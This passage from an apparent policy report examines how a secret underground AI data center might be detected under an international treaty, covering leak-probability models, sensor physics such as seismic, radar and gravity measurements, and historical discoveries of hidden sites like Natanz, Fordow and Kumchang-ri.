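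The number of people who know about the site grows even if the workforce doesn't. If 250 people work there and a fifth of them leave and are replaced each year, about 500 will have worked there after five years. Builders, suppliers, officials and AI researchers could easily bring the total to 1,000.

### How people give a site away

Recruitment can attract attention before the site opens. High-voltage electricians, cooling engineers and network technicians are scarce, and it would look odd if several of them moved to a remote valley with no obvious employer. Workers' families also notice long absences and unexplained moves. Contractors may know only the size of a pump or a door, but that can be enough to estimate what the site could hold.

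Researchers can also reveal a program when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This clue would be weaker for AI because companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

Some people reveal secrets deliberately, and Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, lists moral outrage, a book deal and a plea bargain among the possible motives. Under a treaty, inspectors could encourage whistleblowers and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart consider both methods likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on how well they lie. Both methods could start without new technology. But inspectors can only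 interview people they know about, so they might have to begin at declared data centers, with former colleagues of the secret site's staff.

### A formula for keeping secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He was interested in conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but his formula applies to any group. It assumes that each of N people has the same small chance p of revealing the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. The chance that at least one person talks in a year is

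φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year, so the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

He estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by then:

- PRISM, an American surveillance program, lasted six years. Grimes counted 30,000 people, the entire staff of the National Security Agency.
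- The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, lasted 25 years after a cure existed. He counted 6,700 people.
- The FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence lasted six years after the bureau learned of the problem. He counted 500 people.

The first two cases give a p of about 4 in a million per year, and the FBI case gives 245 in a million. The table shows the resulting chance of exposure within five years.

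| People who know | At the PRISM rate | At the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 97% |

For 1,000 people, the yearly risk is 0.4 percent at the lower rate and about 20 percent at the higher rate. The choice of rate therefore affects the result more than any plausible error in the headcount.

The formula is flawed for very large conspiracies. Because φ can't exceed 1, the calculated chance of exposure in one year never exceeds 63 percent, even if millions of people know. This is why Grimes's conspiracies of roughly 400,000 and 700,000 people both take more than three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure.

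The original formula also fails when the number of people changes. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaces φt with the integral of φ, which adds up the risk over time. An analyst could then use one headcount for the construction years and another for operation, though builders who leave would still know the secret. The model also treats everyone alike. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which later applied the model, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that a guard who has kept quiet for ten years is as likely to talk next year as a new recruit.

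Critics have focused on Grimes's data. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only exposed secrets, since nobody can count the ones that never came out, and that this makes p too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole agencies, which makes p too low for the people who knew the secret. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, its p would be 100 times higher. It is unclear which error is larger.

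The three cases also differ greatly from one another. Doctors published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, which no one would do with a secret data center. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the conspiracy. They worked for the institutions involved and discovered what others were doing. At a hidden cluster, the source could likewise be an accountant or electrician who was never told what the site was for.

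Ross points out that Grimes's argument can't rule out a secret kept by a small group that never needs new members. A data center doesn't fit that exception, because it has to replace staff who leave and hardware that breaks. Hagen's point that temporary secrecy can be enough is a bigger problem for treaty partners, because a state that wants to finish one training run needs to keep the secret for only a few years.

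Public exposure is also the wrong test of whether a foreign government would detect a secret site. Hagen argues that people often ignore or disbelieve leaks, but a government could act on a tip that newspapers would reject, and could check it against satellite images.

### How yearly risks add up

Several small risks can combine into a large one. Suppose that satellite images, heat and power measurements, and purchase records each have a 5 percent chance of exposing a site in a given year, and that people have a 7 percent chance. If these risks are independent, the total is

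1 − 0.95³ × 0.93 ≈ 0.20

or 20 percent a year. The chance that the site stays secret for n years at a constant yearly risk h is (1 − h)ⁿ. For five years at 20 percent, that is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

so the site would stay secret about a third of the time. At 5 percent a year it would do so 77 percent of the time. If a state needed two years to build a site and one to train a model, it would finish undetected about half the time at 20 percent a year.

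The risk of detection would change over time. It is higher while crews are digging, when the cluster starts up, and when new chips arrive. It can rise years later if better sensors appear or an analyst goes back to old images. If the risk were 50 percent in the first year and 12.5 percent in each of the next four, the yearly average would still be 20 percent, but the chance of lasting five years would fall slightly, to 29 percent.

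The risks aren't independent either. Analysts can use a tip from a former employee to decide where to point a satellite, and a suspicious image gives an intelligence service a reason to recruit someone nearby. A site that has stayed hidden for a year is also more likely to be well concealed, which lowers its expected risk in the next. Suppose that half of all hidden sites can never be found and the other half face a 40 percent risk of detection each year. The average risk in the first year is 20 percent. Applying that average every year would suggest that 33 percent of the sites last five years, but 54 percent would, because the survivors are mostly the well-concealed ones. Using an average risk can therefore make long-term secrecy look harder than it is.

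### Cover from military bases

A closed military area already has the guards, fences, trucks and restricted airspace that would look strange elsewhere, so a secret site there needs no new explanation for them. The staff have security clearances and can go to prison for talking, and their families are used to not asking about work. New tunnels at a missile base might attract attention without suggesting an AI cluster.

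Some military programs have kept their secrets from the public for years. The United States began flying the F-117 stealth fighter in 1981, based it at a remote airfield in Nevada, and didn't acknowledge it until 1988, although the press had long reported rumors about it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak and stayed out of public view for three years. At the PRISM rate, Grimes's formula would give a group of that size a 70 percent chance of exposure over those three years. But most of the workers didn't know what they were making, which means that far fewer than 125,000 people could have revealed the project's purpose.

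Soviet intelligence had sources inside the Manhattan Project long before the public heard of it. A hidden AI cluster would likewise be harder to conceal from a treaty partner or rival than from the press, because the partner or rival would search much more thoroughly. Foreign intelligence services also watch military areas closely, as analysts watched the older tunnels near Natanz.

A base hides people and trucks better than it hides electricity and heat. If it normally draws 10 MW, adding the 100 MW example would increase its power use elevenfold. The base would need new transformers or generators and new outlets for the heat. Foreign analysts may already have years of earlier images of the area to compare with new ones.

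## Sensors used to find and characterize underground works

Satellite images can reveal a tunnel entrance but seldom show what lies behind it. Other sensors can detect the vibration of pumps, the magnetic field of machinery, or the slightly weaker gravity above a cavern. In a 1999 JASON study, Happer and colleagues surveyed these methods for DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had asked for promising ways to characterize underground facilities. They concentrated on sensors that either work from more than a kilometer away or can be hidden near a site.

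The panel notes that almost every earlier report on the problem found "no silver bullets". Each piece of evidence is ambiguous on its own, so analysts have to combine measurements with human sources. The table is a shortened version of the panel's comparison.

| Method | What it reveals | Range | Covert? | Outlook in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery and change detection | Adits, shape | Aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
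| Power-line monitoring | Machinery, current and voltage | About 100 m | Yes | Promising |
| Spectroscopy | Effluents, nuclear work | Aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
| Vibration sensing | Presence and location of machines | Laser: aircraft or satellite; geophone: up to 1 km | Yes | Promising |
| Chemical and biological sensors | Chemical and biological agents | On site only | Maybe | Promising |
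| Passive electromagnetic sensing | Location of machinery | About 1 km | Yes | Uncertain |
| Passive seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | Yes | Uncertain |
| Active seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | No | Uncertain |
| Electromagnetic induction | Size, shape | On site only | Maybe | Not promising |
| Gravity gradiometer | Size, shape | About 100 m | Maybe | Uncertain |

The panel had weapons plants and command bunkers in mind. A data center gives off heat and perhaps water vapor but no nerve agent or uranium dust, so spectroscopy and chemical sensors would detect little. But its pumps, fans and transformers run day and night, which favors methods that detect machinery noise.

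### Vibration in the rock

A pump that is slightly out of balance shakes its foundation on every turn, and the rock carries the vibration away as a seismic wave. A geophone can record this wave by using a magnet and a coil to turn ground motion into a voltage. Happer and colleagues consider frequencies of about 10 to 250 hertz the most useful. In solid rock, where the waves travel at about 5,000 meters per second, these frequencies have wavelengths of 500 to 20 meters.

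Rock absorbs some of a wave's energy in every cycle, so high frequencies fade over shorter distances. The rate depends on the quality factor Q, which can be as low as 10 to 30 near the surface. After Q wavelengths, absorption alone reduces the wave's amplitude to about 4 percent of its original value. At 250 hertz, that happens within 200 to 600 meters in rock. The panel wants sensors at least that close. In soil, they would have to be within 20 to 60 meters.

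With the usual expression for absorption, the panel's estimate of the ground's speed at a distance R from a machine is

A ≈ 2.5 μm/s × (100 m ÷ R) × √(P ÷ 1 W) × e^(−πfR/(Qc))

where P is the power that enters the rock as vibration, f is the frequency and c is the wave speed. Suppose a cooling pump turns 25 times per second and passes a hundredth of a watt into rock with a Q of 20. At 500 meters, the ground would move at 0.034 micrometers per second. The natural noise at a fairly noisy site is about 0.01 in a one-second measurement, so a geophone could detect the pump almost at once. At 5 kilometers the signal would be only 0.0001, too weak to find in that noise even after an hour of averaging.

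The figure of a hundredth of a watt is a guess, because the study doesn't estimate how much machine vibration passes into the rock. The result isn't very sensitive to this guess, because amplitude grows with the square root of power, so a hundred times the power gives only ten times the amplitude. The 1 GW example would have more and larger pumps, but ten times the vibration power would only about triple the signal.

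Pumps that run constantly are easier for a nearby sensor to detect, because averaging the signal over time reduces random noise but preserves a steady tone. Three geophones can locate the source of the tone, and a larger group surrounding it gives a more accurate position. At the highest frequencies, the error is around 20 to 50 meters in rock, and depth is harder to determine than horizontal position. An observer could learn roughly where the pump rooms are, but the pumps alone would not distinguish a compute site from a mine that pumps out water.

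The High Flux Isotope Reactor, a research reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, runs at 85 megawatts, so its cooling system handles almost as much heat as the 100 MW example would release. *Seismo-acoustic Characteristics of HFIR Cooling Tower Fans and Pumps* (2021) reports that every seismic station in the study, the farthest 120 meters away, picked up the three cooling-tower pumps, and that signal strength alone was enough to locate the source. Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor*, monitored four operating cycles with sound sensors 69, 101 and 914 meters from the cooling towers. All these sensors were on the laboratory's own land, and the towers are on the surface.

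Low frequencies travel much farther. *Detection and localization of low frequency industrial noise* (Marcillo and Maccarthy, 2018) reports that industrial vibration can be observed several tens of kilometers away. That fits the absorption rule, by which a 2.5-hertz wave, with a wavelength of 2 kilometers in rock, fades to 4 percent over 20 to 60 kilometers. Marcillo says in the Seismological Society of America's *Mapping Industrial “Hum” in the U.S* (2019) that the sources are "big machines" such as wind turbines, hydropower turbines and large pumping stations.

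Large fans also produce tones at the frequency with which their blades pass a fixed point, according to *The detection of wind-turbine noise in seismic records*. An eight-bladed cooling-tower fan that turns twice per second would hum at 16 hertz, and the hum would fade to 4 percent of its initial strength within about 3 to 9 kilometers. A seismic station might record it, but along with many similar signals. *Mapping seismic tonal noise in the contiguous United States* (Marcillo and MacCarthy, 2020) found about 1.5 million tonal signals in one year of data from 1,732 stations.

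### Lasers and fiber-optic cables

A laser vibrometer measures vibration without touching the surface. It bounces a laser beam off the surface, whose motion shifts the frequency of the returning light by

Δf = 2v ÷ λ

where v is the surface's speed and λ is the laser's wavelength. For a speed of 1 micrometer per second and an infrared laser of 1.064 micrometers, the shift is about 2 hertz in a light wave of 280 trillion hertz. Instruments can measure this, but turbulent air along the beam adds false shifts. Happer and colleagues report noise about 30 times that of a geophone in the calmest air, and 300 to 1,000 times in strong daytime turbulence.

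They conclude that laser measurements of the ground are impractical from more than a fraction of a kilometer away, but their table gives the laser's range as "aircraft/satellite". Much of the difference is due to the target, because vents, exposed pipes and transformers vibrate more strongly than the ground above a tunnel. Litton, a defense contractor, had measured the vibration of an exhaust stack above underground generators and detected a 1-megawatt tunnel-boring machine working 50 meters down. It argued from these tests that aircraft and satellites could make similar measurements of some targets.

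A data center's machinery is much quieter than a boring machine. The pump in the earlier example, 100 meters underground, would move the surface above it at about 0.23 micrometers per second, which is below the noise of just under 1 micrometer per second that Litton expected from its sensors in a one-second measurement. Rows of radiators would be an easier target. A good photograph would already show them, but a laser could help show which fans were running.

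Distributed acoustic sensing, which turns a fiber-optic cable into a long row of vibration sensors, has advanced a lot since 1999. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) explains that an instrument at one end sends pulses of light down the fiber, and tiny imperfections scatter some of the light back. Vibrations stretch and squeeze the fiber, which alters the returning light, and the time the altered light takes to return shows where the vibration occurred. The method also works with unused telephone and internet cables.

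*Distributed Acoustic Fiber Sensing for Research Campuses and Large Scientific Infrastructures* (Bölt, Cristiano and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week test in Hamburg in May 2021. The test used 12 kilometers of fiber, part of it in the tunnel of an X-ray laser, with a measuring point every meter. The fiber picked up cooling pumps, air conditioning, a transformer house and loudspeaker announcements in the tunnel. It also recorded the two axles of a bus crossing a manhole cover 10 meters above the tunnel.

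Fiber-optic sensing would suit an underground data center that its owner has opened to inspectors, because one cable could show which pumps and transformers were running in each hall. A foreign intelligence service would need a cable close to the mountain and access to one end of it, and the host state probably controls both. *Monitoring a Nuclear Research Reactor with Traditional and Non-Traditional Vibration Measurements* compares fiber with ordinary sensors at the Oak Ridge reactor and reports two drawbacks of fiber, which tends to be more sensitive to environmental conditions and mixes sound with ground vibration in an unknown way.

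A transformer's vibration could, in principle, also give a clue to what the computers are doing. Its windings vibrate at twice the grid frequency, and more strongly when they carry more current. Unsmoothed power swings from AI training would make the vibration pulse every few seconds or faster. A sensor within a few hundred meters might record the pulsing, but the power smoothing that ordinary operators already use would weaken or remove it.

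### Ground that sinks

Tunneling usually removes slightly more ground than the finished tunnel occupies. The surrounding soil or rock moves into the gap, and over months the movement can reach the surface as a shallow trough. Radar satellites can measure the trough by comparing the phase of the returning wave in images taken at different times. If the ground moves a distance d away from the satellite, the phase changes by

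Δφ = 4πd ÷ λ

For the 5.5-centimeter waves of Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, one full cycle corresponds to about 28 millimeters of movement.

Happer and colleagues give the example of a tunnel 4.25 meters wide and 13.4 meters deep in clay at Willington Quay in England. The surface above it had sunk 2.2 centimeters after 23 days and 8 centimeters after 504 days. Engineers estimate the greatest settlement above a tunnel as

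S ≈ V A ÷ (2.5 i)

where A is the tunnel's cross-section and V is the lost ground as a fraction of it. The trough's half-width, i, is about half the tunnel's depth. With the panel's typical loss of 10 percent, the formula gives 8.5 centimeters for Willington Quay, close to the real figure.

Hard rock moves far less. If the loss were 0.1 percent, a gallery with Intacture's cross-section, 100 meters deep, would lower the surface by only 0.7 millimeters. The 100 MW example would need about ten galleries, each 190 meters long. If they were spaced 30 meters apart, their troughs would overlap and lower the surface by nearly 3 millimeters. The 1 GW example would cause about the same settlement over ten times the area.

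Long series of images can reveal movements of a few millimeters on bare, stable ground, though water vapor can shift a single measurement by centimeters. Satellites have improved most in this area since 1999. European radar satellites then usually returned to the same track every 35 days, while Sentinel-1 returns every 6 to 12 days and its images are free. Companies such as Finland's ICEYE run fleets of small radar satellites that can revisit a site daily. Forest, snow and steep slopes still make the measurements less reliable, and hidden sites are likely to be in such terrain.

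Software can search these measurements over large areas. *Deep Learning Framework for Detecting Ground Deformation in the Built Environment* (2020) describes a program that found several types of ground movement in British data from 2015 to 2019. Its developers trained it partly on simulated tunnels because they had too few real examples. Landslides, old mines and groundwater pumping also move the ground, so an unexplained trough would be a reason to investigate further but not proof of a hidden site. A cluster in a converted mine might cause no new settlement.

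The panel also suggested using radar to find entrances. A radar pulse that enters an adit travels to the end and back, so it returns late and smears across an ordinary image. Processing the data again with an assumed delay would focus that echo into a bright point, and the delay would give the adit's depth. Happer and colleagues had tested this only in a simple computer simulation. The method would work best from a low-flying aircraft, and a door just inside the entrance would hide the rest of the tunnel.

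### Weaker gravity above a cavern

A cavern contains less mass than the rock around it, so gravity directly above it is slightly weaker. For a compact cavern of volume V in rock of density ρ, with its center at depth z, the reduction is

Δg ≈ G ρ V ÷ z²

where G is the gravitational constant. Geologists use the milligal, about a millionth of normal gravity. They also measure the gradient, the rate at which gravity changes with height, which is about 2GρV/z³ above the cavern. Its unit, the eotvos (E), is 0.0001 milligal per meter.

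The table gives the results of these formulas for the smallest volumes estimated earlier, assuming each is a single cavern in limestone with a density of 2.7 tonnes per cubic meter. The depths are realistic, since the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) puts many command centers and missile tunnels between 100 and 400 meters underground, most of them less than 250 meters deep.

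| Cavern | Depth | Gravity change at the surface | Gradient at the surface | Gradient 100 m above the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW example, 160,000 m³ | 100 m | 0.29 milligal | 58 E | 7 E |
| 100 MW example, 160,000 m³ | 300 m | 0.03 milligal | 2 E | 0.9 E |
| 1 GW example, 1.6 million m³ | 100 m | 2.9 milligals | 580 E | 72 E |
| 1 GW example, 1.6 million m³ | 300 m | 0.32 milligal | 21 E | 9 E |

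Happer and colleagues estimate that an instrument can detect changes in gravity as small as about 1 milligal from a moving vehicle or aircraft and 0.01 milligal when stationary. A careful survey on foot could therefore detect the smaller cavern at either depth, but an aircraft could not. Dividing the same space into ten parallel galleries would reduce the change to 0.12 milligal at 100 meters but barely affect it at 300 meters.

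In practice, uneven geology limits detection more than the instrument does. A patch of loose soil 10 meters thicker than its surroundings can weaken gravity by 0.2 milligal, almost as much as the smaller cavern at 100 meters. A 10-centimeter error in the instrument's height changes the reading by 0.03 milligal, enough to hide the cavern at 300 meters. On a mountainside, surveyors would also have to subtract the pull of nearby slopes.

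Gravity gradients are better for finding edges, and an instrument that measures them from a moving vehicle can cancel much of the vehicle's own acceleration. The panel cites limits of 0.5 to 1 E for ships and aircraft. At those limits, an aircraft flying 100 meters above the ground could find the smaller cavern at 100 meters and might barely find it at 300. Hills produce much larger gradients, however, so the survey would need a very accurate terrain model.

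Quantum sensors are a newer way to measure gravity gradients. They drop two clouds of very cold atoms, one above the other, and use laser pulses to measure the difference in the clouds' acceleration. In *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (2025), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues put one in a minivan and drove it through a small wood in China. An ordinary gravimeter had found a single anomaly of 0.15 milligal there. The quantum sensor showed two separate structures, a basement room and a water reservoir, and its readings gave the depth of the water to within a few centimeters.

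Both structures were less than a meter below the surface. Repeated readings at the same spot differed by 15 eötvös on average, so the sensor might detect the smaller cavern at 100 meters but not at 300. A light wind rocked the van enough to interrupt measurements, and leveling the instrument took up to five minutes at each stop. Even a perfect gravity sensor would reveal only an empty space, which an old mine would be expected to contain.

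### Magnetic fields and radio waves

Electrical machinery leaks magnetic fields that alternate at the frequency of the grid or the speed of the motors. At such low frequencies, rock barely blocks them. The skin depth, the distance over which the field falls to 37 percent, is roughly 500√(r/f) meters, where r is the rock's resistivity in ohm-meters and f is the frequency in hertz. At 50 hertz in granite of 1,000 ohm-meters, the skin depth is more than 2 kilometers.

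Distance weakens the field much faster, because the field of a compact machine falls with the cube of distance. Suppose the machinery in a hall produces the same stray field as a current of 1,000 amperes around a loop of 1 square meter. The field would be 0.1 nanotesla at 100 meters and 0.0001 nanotesla at 1 kilometer. Happer and colleagues say commercial coils could detect far weaker fields with about 100 seconds of averaging, but natural noise from lightning and the upper atmosphere raises the minimum detectable field. They propose measuring the vertical part of the field, where that noise may be weaker.

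For a data center, the supply cable is a bigger problem. The buried cable in the earlier example, with an imbalance of 1 ampere, produces about 0.2 nanotesla at a kilometer, 2,000 times the field of this machinery. A sensor would have to look for motor speeds and other frequencies that the cable doesn't carry. Marmugi, Gori and colleagues (2017), in *Remote detection of rotating machinery with a portable atomic magnetometer*, detected rotating machinery behind a wall, which is much easier than detecting it through a mountain.

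Active methods send low-frequency radio waves into the ground and measure how a tunnel disturbs them. Happer and colleagues say prospectors can usually detect a cavity at depths up to about three times its diameter. In Alaska, the contractor APTI located a 2.5-meter mine tunnel 25 meters down in uniform rock. A test on a 5-meter tunnel nearly 60 meters under Texas gave the correct depth in 1995, but early results from a later run were less encouraging.

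A data center would in one respect be easier to detect than an empty tunnel, because it is full of metal cables and pipes. *Detection of Underground Structures and Tunnels*, by Mack, Moses and colleagues, describes a 1993 comparison of six methods at a smuggling tunnel under the border between California and Mexico. The best, according to an Army report, was a radio method that detects currents in a tunnel's conductors. Mack and colleagues wrote their paper with the firm that developed this method, so they had an interest in the result.

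All these surveys need access to the ground above the site. APTI took readings 4 meters apart. At that spacing, an area 300 meters square would need about 5,600 readings. Groundwater also distorts the results, and the panel considered the method easy to defeat.

### The agencies that do this work

The U.S. Underground Facility Analysis Center has specialized in finding and characterizing underground works since 1997. The Steady State's *Dismissing Our Intelligence Collection*, an essay by the retired defense official Martha Duncan, describes it as part of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The center's first supporters included the CIA, the National Security Agency, the U.S. Geological Survey and the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which uses seismic sensors to detect nuclear tests. The center's staff includes engineers, geologists and image analysts.

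Duncan wrote the essay to defend the agency after the president dismissed its assessment of the damage from the 2025 strikes on Iran. It gives no examples of sites the center found. She says there are more than 10,000 underground facilities worldwide. In 2005, the National Research Council reported about 10,000 hard and deeply buried targets in the territory of potential adversaries, so her number may be old. Either way, there are far too many sites for the center to surround each with sensors, and a hidden AI cluster could be inside one it has already listed as something else.

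### Getting close enough

Happer and colleagues saw the greatest promise in small sensors placed near a site. Aircraft could drop spike-mounted geophones that would bury themselves in the ground and report by radio or laser. Combining their signals would require knowing each geophone's position to within about half a wavelength, or 10 meters for a 250-hertz wave in rock. DARPA later released *Autonomous Underground Microborer*, a study of a self-guided drill that would get even closer to deeply buried facilities to characterize them.

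Searching a whole region with geophones would be impractical. Even if each one covered a radius of 600 meters, the panel's most favorable figure for high frequencies in rock, Guizhou's 176,000 square kilometers would need about 190,000 of them. A few dozen might be enough around one suspected mountain.

Zhang and colleagues took their minivan to the wood because they had already seen an underground entrance there and suspected an air-raid tunnel. When the readings showed something more complicated, they asked the site's managers to let them in. Anyone looking for a hidden AI cluster would also need a reason to suspect a particular mountain, and would have to place sensors there either with the host state's permission or without its knowledge.

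## How past underground facilities were discovered

The first clue to an underground site has sometimes come from satellite images, and sometimes from defectors, exiles or accidents. Governments keep many of the details secret, so several dates in the table are approximate.

| Site | Construction began | First suspicion | Public exposure | First known clue | What outsiders misjudged or couldn't tell |
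|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels under the Korean border | Unknown | 1973 | 1974–1990 | Tremors, steam, defectors | How many tunnels there were |
| Tarhuna, Libya | Early 1990s | By 1993 | 1993 | Undisclosed | Whether it would ever make chemical weapons |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | By 2002 | August 2002 | Exiles' announcement; original source disputed | Which nuclear process it was for |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or earlier | Several years before 2009 | September 2009 | Undisclosed | Its purpose, for several years |
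| Kumchang-ri, North Korea | By 1989 | 1989 | August 1998 | Satellite images of tunnels and pipelines | Its supposed nuclear purpose |
| Military complex near Beijing | Mid-2024 | By January 2025 | January 2025 | Satellite images | Its purpose, still unconfirmed |

### Tunnels under the Korean border

The demilitarized zone, a strip about 4 km wide and 250 km long, separates North and South Korea. In November 1974 a South Korean army patrol in its western sector noticed a line of unusual vegetation, and later saw steam rising from the ground. A North Korean tunnel lay underneath, and the diggers had left so recently that a lunchbox was still warm. *Tunnel Detection* (Vesecky, Nierenberg and Despain, 1980), an earlier JASON report, describes this discovery and the next two.

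The first tunnel was 1.2 meters high and wide, and only about half a meter below the surface. Steam from a deep tunnel would have been much less likely to reach the patrol.

The second tunnel ran through granite 50 to 100 meters down. Troops had felt tremors in the area in November 1973, and instruments had recorded many explosions. Photographs and defectors' accounts gave a general location, and South Korean scientists then used the noise of blasting and drilling to narrow it down. This was difficult because artillery practice, fortification work and mining caused several thousand other explosions near the zone each month. Happer and colleagues report that the North Koreans also timed artillery practice to cover their blasting.

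To hit the tunnel itself, the South planned 69 boreholes, each 100 meters deep, across a strip 225 meters wide. Crews had finished 44 by December 1974, when a drill broke through and some 6,000 liters of drilling fluid drained away. If the holes were evenly spaced in one row, they were about 3.3 meters apart. The tunnel was 2.2 meters wide, so even the complete row would have had only about a two-in-three chance of hitting it.

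An underground explosion, apparently the diggers' mistake, revealed a third tunnel in October 1978. Engineers then needed three months to locate it precisely and dig down to it. Vesecky and colleagues estimate that about one division of armed troops per hour could have entered South Korea through the finished tunnel.

By 1990 the search had found only one more tunnel, although it had occupied hundreds of South Korean and American personnel for 16 years and they had access to the ground on the southern side. Happer and colleagues attribute the four discoveries mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. The searchers mostly used drills and geophysical instruments to pinpoint tunnels they already suspected.

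Defectors said North Korea had completed about a dozen tunnels by the 1970s. If they were right, the searchers had found at most a third of them. The share could be smaller, because the first and third tunnels were unfinished and may not be among the dozen. But defectors can repeat rumors or count the same tunnel twice, so the total is uncertain.

A data center should be easier to find than these tunnels. The second tunnel was about 3.5 km long but had a volume of only about 15,000 cubic meters, about 4% of the rock in the combined estimate for the 100 MW example. It also needed very little electricity. But the Korean searchers knew which border the tunnels had to cross, while someone looking for a hidden cluster might have to search a whole country.

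### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building a nuclear site near Natanz. The group credited its own sources inside Iran, but journalists later reported that a foreign intelligence service, perhaps Israel's, had supplied the information. American officials said they already knew about the site. It is therefore unclear who found it first or how.

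The exiles had the right place but described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December 2002, the Institute for Science and International Security used commercial satellite images to identify it as a probable centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. It helped that crews had not yet buried the two largest halls, which they were building in an open pit. International inspectors visited in February 2003, six months after the exiles' announcement, and confirmed that the site was for enrichment.

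At Fordow, near Qom, Iran put a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain on a military base. American officials said in September 2009 that they had watched the site for several years. They said they had waited for stronger evidence because tunnels at an early stage of construction could have several uses. In November 2007, American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran had probably not restarted secret enrichment work by the middle of that year.

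On 21 September 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was building a second enrichment plant, apparently after realizing that other governments knew about it. The United States, Britain and France made the site public four days later. Inspectors arrived in October and found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, with none yet installed.

Iran said work on the Fordow enrichment plant started in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images showing construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Once analysts knew the site mattered, they could use old images to check Iran's account, though the images didn't show what the earliest tunnels were for.

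The governments have not said which clue first led them to Fordow. They may have started with images, an informant or intercepted messages, so the case is weak evidence about which method works best. The announcement also came long after the discovery, so its date is a poor measure of how long Iran kept the site secret from rival governments.

### Tarhuna

Press reports in 1993 said the United States suspected Libya of building an underground chemical weapons plant near Tarhuna, southeast of Tripoli. In 1996, CIA director John Deutch called it the largest such plant in the world. Libya said the tunnels were for an irrigation project, which was plausible because the country was then laying a huge network of water pipelines.

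The US government did not explain how it had first identified the site. Some later evidence came from the supply chain. In August 1996, German authorities arrested two businessmen suspected of exporting control equipment for the plant. Such equipment is better evidence of a chemical plant than a tunnel entrance is, though it may also have ordinary industrial uses.

Libya agreed to give up its chemical weapons in December 2003. The mustard gas it declared came from an older surface plant at Rabta, and no public evidence shows that Tarhuna ever produced any. No one disputes that the tunnels at Tarhuna existed, but American officials may have misread their purpose, or publicity and pressure may have stopped Libya from finishing the plant.

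### The false alarm at Kumchang-ri

Kumchang-ri, in northwestern North Korea, is the best-documented case of outsiders finding a large underground site and misjudging its purpose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* (an alternative spelling) says that satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines under construction there in 1989. Analysts became more suspicious when they learned that the military crew working there had also built Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center. The amount of excavated soil also seemed to indicate a space large enough for a hidden reactor or a plant to extract plutonium from reactor fuel. Analysts thought dams and a pipeline might be part of a reactor's cooling system.

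The digging mattered because North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its existing nuclear program and not build more reactors of the same type. American officials briefed a few members of Congress on the digging in the spring of 1998. According to Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998), The New York Times reported that day that American intelligence agencies believed the complex was the centerpiece of an effort to revive the frozen program. The Los Angeles Times reported analysts' estimate of the workforce in *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*.

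Doubts appeared within days. Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* (1998) cites a source who said that experts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency leaned toward the view that the site had an industrial or military purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), officials who tracked secret nuclear programs at three American agencies had not been told of any such plant. Workers had not begun pouring cement for its foundation, and even analysts who believed a reactor was being built thought it was two to six years from completion.

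In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones (1998) warned that the photographs could not settle the question. Quinones, a former American diplomat, had made thirteen trips to North Korea and found that many factories and most military installations there were underground. At the Myohyang mountain resort, he had seen thousands of workers tunneling into a mountainside covered with huge piles of crushed granite. They were building an exhibition hall for gifts to the country's leader, Kim Jong Il.

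Quinones also said that in 1997 he had flown close to the reported site in a rented North Korean army helicopter and seen nothing unusual. Early press reports had put the site northeast of Yongbyon, but it is to the northwest, so his flight was irrelevant to Kumchang-ri. He was right, though, that someone would have to visit to find out what the tunnels were for.

Arranging that visit took nine months. In November 1998, 12 hours of talks in Pyongyang ended without acceptable terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korea initially said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million for access. The two governments reached an agreement in March 1999. NTI says North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection. The United States insisted that its food aid was strictly humanitarian,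 according to the Arms Control Association, and also agreed to help North Korea grow potatoes.

Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's account of a visit to North Korea by fourteen Americans in May 1999. After an orientation tour, the team spent two days crossing the tunnels by routes it chose. It measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex. Most of the tunnels were bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there. On the surface, it saw unfinished dams and an electric substation.

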